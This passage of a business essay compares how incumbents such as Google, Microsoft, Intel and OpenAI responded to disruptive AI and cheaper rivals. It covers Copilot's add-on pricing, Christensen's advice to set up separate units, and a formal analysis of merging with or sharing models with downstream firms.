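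Google was late, and this hurt it mainly in chatbots. In October 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 800 million users a week, while Alphabet reported 650 million a month for Gemini. The gap was wider than it looks, because a service has at least as many monthly users as weekly ones. A year later Gemini passed 1 billion monthly users. Google also reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 for a deal with Character.AI that brought Shazeer back. Search also had at least one setback. In May 2025 Apple executive Eddy Cue testified that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen in April for the first time, and blamed AI. Google replied that its total searches were still growing.

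Being late hurt Google less in search because it already reached its users through Android, Chrome and payments to other companies. It paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari, according to court documents. So far, Google's position in search fits the outcome in *Disruptive Timing* in which the incumbent switches late and survives alongside the entrant. Its position among developers is less settled. Its share of tokens on Vercel's gateway fell sharply in mid-2026, but Forlini reports that its Neon model, released in late November, has been gaining share on OpenRouter.

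### Microsoft's paid add-on

Microsoft charged extra for its AI assistant. Microsoft 365 Copilot, a different product from GitHub Copilot, works in Word, Excel, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. It went on sale to large companies in November 2023 at $30 per user a month, on top of an office subscription that cost $36 or $57 in their two main plans. Copilot therefore raised the price by 83 or 53 percent.

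Rickard argues in *Copilot is an Incumbent Business Model* that assistants like Copilot are the opposite of disruptive. They make existing work faster for existing customers, so they don't open a new market, and they make software more expensive, so they aren't a low-end product. Rickard expects them to earn a lot of money because most people will pay to save time. But the higher price may leave room for a newcomer at the bottom of the market.

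Uptake was slow. In January 2026 Microsoft reported 15 million paid seats, about 3 percent of its more than 450 million business subscriptions. At the full price, those seats would bring in $5.4 billion a year. Microsoft could have earned the same by charging every business subscriber $1 more a month.

Since then, Microsoft's pricing has moved in that direction. In December 2025 it announced that its two main plans for large companies would each cost $3 more from July 2026. It also started selling a $21 version of Copilot to smaller businesses, and it gives business subscribers a basic AI chat at no extra charge, which fills part of the gap Rickard describes. For households, Microsoft added Copilot to the main subscription in January 2025 and raised the price by $3 a month. Australia's consumer regulator sued that October, alleging that the company had not told some 2.7 million customers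 they could keep a cheaper plan without Copilot. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds.

A price rise across the whole base brings in more money than an add-on, but people who don't want the AI pay it too. An add-on shows more clearly who values the product. More than two years after the full Copilot launched, 97 percent of Microsoft's business seats still didn't have it. Some employers may have thought the free chat was enough, and others may have paid for ChatGPT or Claude instead.

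### A separate unit

*The Innovator's Dilemma* uses pairs of cases to support Christensen's advice that a disruptive business should have its own division, small enough for small orders to matter. Quantum, which made 8-inch disk drives, financed employees who wanted to start a company selling a thin 3.5-inch drive for desktop computers, and kept 80 percent of it. When its own sales collapsed a few years later, Quantum bought the rest and put the new company's managers in charge. By 1994, Quantum sold more drives than any other maker.

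Woolworth and Dayton Hudson, two American retailers, both opened discount stores in 1962. Woolworth later combined the management of its discount chain, Woolco, and its ordinary stores, and closed Woolco's American stores about twenty years after the chain opened. Dayton Hudson kept its discount chain, Target, separate, and Target eventually became the whole company.

*The Ambidextrous Organization* (2004), by Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman, examined 35 attempts by established companies to launch a very different product. More than 90 percent succeeded when the company gave the product its own unit but had the same senior managers oversee both businesses, compared with about a quarter of those that stayed inside the existing structure. The successful separate units were less isolated than Christensen's advice suggests they should be, because shared managers let them draw on the parent's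 money, customers and skills.

Setting up a separate unit doesn't always work, and Christensen's examples leave out the failures. Large American airlines repeatedly launched low-cost brands to compete with Southwest. Delta's Song flew from 2003 to 2006, and United's Ted lasted about five years. Both kept many of their parents' costs, so they charged low fares without having Southwest's business model.

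Intel didn't need to isolate Celeron from its main business because the chip used the same processor design as the Pentium II and went to the same computer makers. A separate unit matters more when the new product needs different customers or a different way of making money, as phone chips did.

AI companies have rarely followed Christensen's advice to set up a separate unit since 2025. Meta formed a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in mid-2025 and hired Alexandr Wang from outside to lead it, but the group aims to build the most capable models, not to undercut Meta's main products. Chegg's separate training unit shrank along with its main business. Google did the opposite of separating when it merged its two main AI research groups in 2023 and later moved the Gemini app's team into the combined group. If a company believes AI will change its main product, a separate unit may be the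 wrong choice, because the parent itself needs the new skills.

### Buying the entrant or opening the model

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor joined a model developer to a popular tool. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this kind of merger mathematically. The combined firm no longer charges itself a fee for the AI model, so it invests more in adapting the model, but it also commits to that model when a rival's might suit it better. The merger raises the two firms' joint profit if experience with a particular model makes that model much cheaper to adapt, and can lower their profit otherwise. The second case may apply to Cursor, since much of its appeal was that programmers could choose among several companies' models.

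Xu and colleagues also study when an incumbent should share its technology with the firms that build on it. The answer depends on how much those firms learn about one particular model by using it:

- If they learn little, the incumbent should share everything, charge a high fee and accept that customers will leave when a rival arrives.
- If they learn more, it should keep the high fee but share less, to make leaving harder.
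- If they learn a great deal, it should charge a low fee and share more again, since their experience will keep them.

OpenAI's behaviour doesn't match any of these neatly. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, according to IMD's *How a 30-Year-Old Chart Explains Intel’s Fall, Nvidia’s Rise, and DeepSeek’s Disruption* (2025). That August, OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, but kept its best models closed. The gpt-oss models are a cheap tier in which the model itself is free. Meta went the other way, releasing Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights after making its Llama models widely available.

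### What the early responders had in common

| Incumbent | Response | Delay | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Cheap tier | About a year after cheap PCs took off, then a second, stronger attempt | Won back the low end at lower average prices, while AMD moved upmarket |
| OpenAI | Cheap tier, then a cut to its top model | Three to six weeks after GPT-5.6's launch | Much higher use, unknown effect on profit |
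| Google | Replaced part of its own product | 18 to 30 months after ChatGPT | Search revenue grew, but ChatGPT kept its lead in chatbots through 2025 |
| Microsoft | Paid add-on | A year after ChatGPT | About 3 percent of business seats by January 2026 |

Most of the fast responses put little of the company's profit at risk. Celeron earned less than 5 percent of Intel's profit, and Luna handled a tiny share of OpenAI's tokens on OpenRouter before the cuts. Google could begin with searches that had no ads, and Microsoft's add-on left its subscriptions untouched. These cases are consistent with the idea that incumbents delay because of cannibalization, since incumbents may respond sooner where there is less to cannibalize. Google took longest, and it had the most advertising revenue at risk.

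Intel, Google and Microsoft also sold their new products to existing users, through the same computer makers, browsers and office contracts. By Christensen's definition, this response is closer to a sustaining innovation, which incumbents are good at. Intel did poorly in phones, where it had few existing customers, which suggests how much those customers mattered.

An early response also needs a larger business to pay for it. Intel had Xeon and the Pentium line, Google had search ads, and Microsoft had hundreds of millions of subscriptions. Chegg responded to ChatGPT before Google added AI to search for the public, but it had no larger business to fund the change. OpenAI has large operating losses and depends on investors instead.

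Managers have to notice a threat before they can act on it. Grove warned that a company's data describe its past, and that senior managers are often among the last to see a major change because the people who bring bad news tend to be junior and afraid. At Intel, the market for cheap PCs looked too small to matter until managers stopped judging it by its share of worldwide sales. AI companies have less excuse for noticing late, since OpenRouter, Vercel and Ramp publish figures that show within weeks where customers are going.

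Incumbents have a harder time responding when an entrant reaches their main product. Intel could afford a price war over Celeron, but a $50 cut on its Pentium chips would have cost it about fifteen times as much as the same cut cost AMD. OpenAI lowered Sol's price six weeks after launch, when cheaper models were already close behind.
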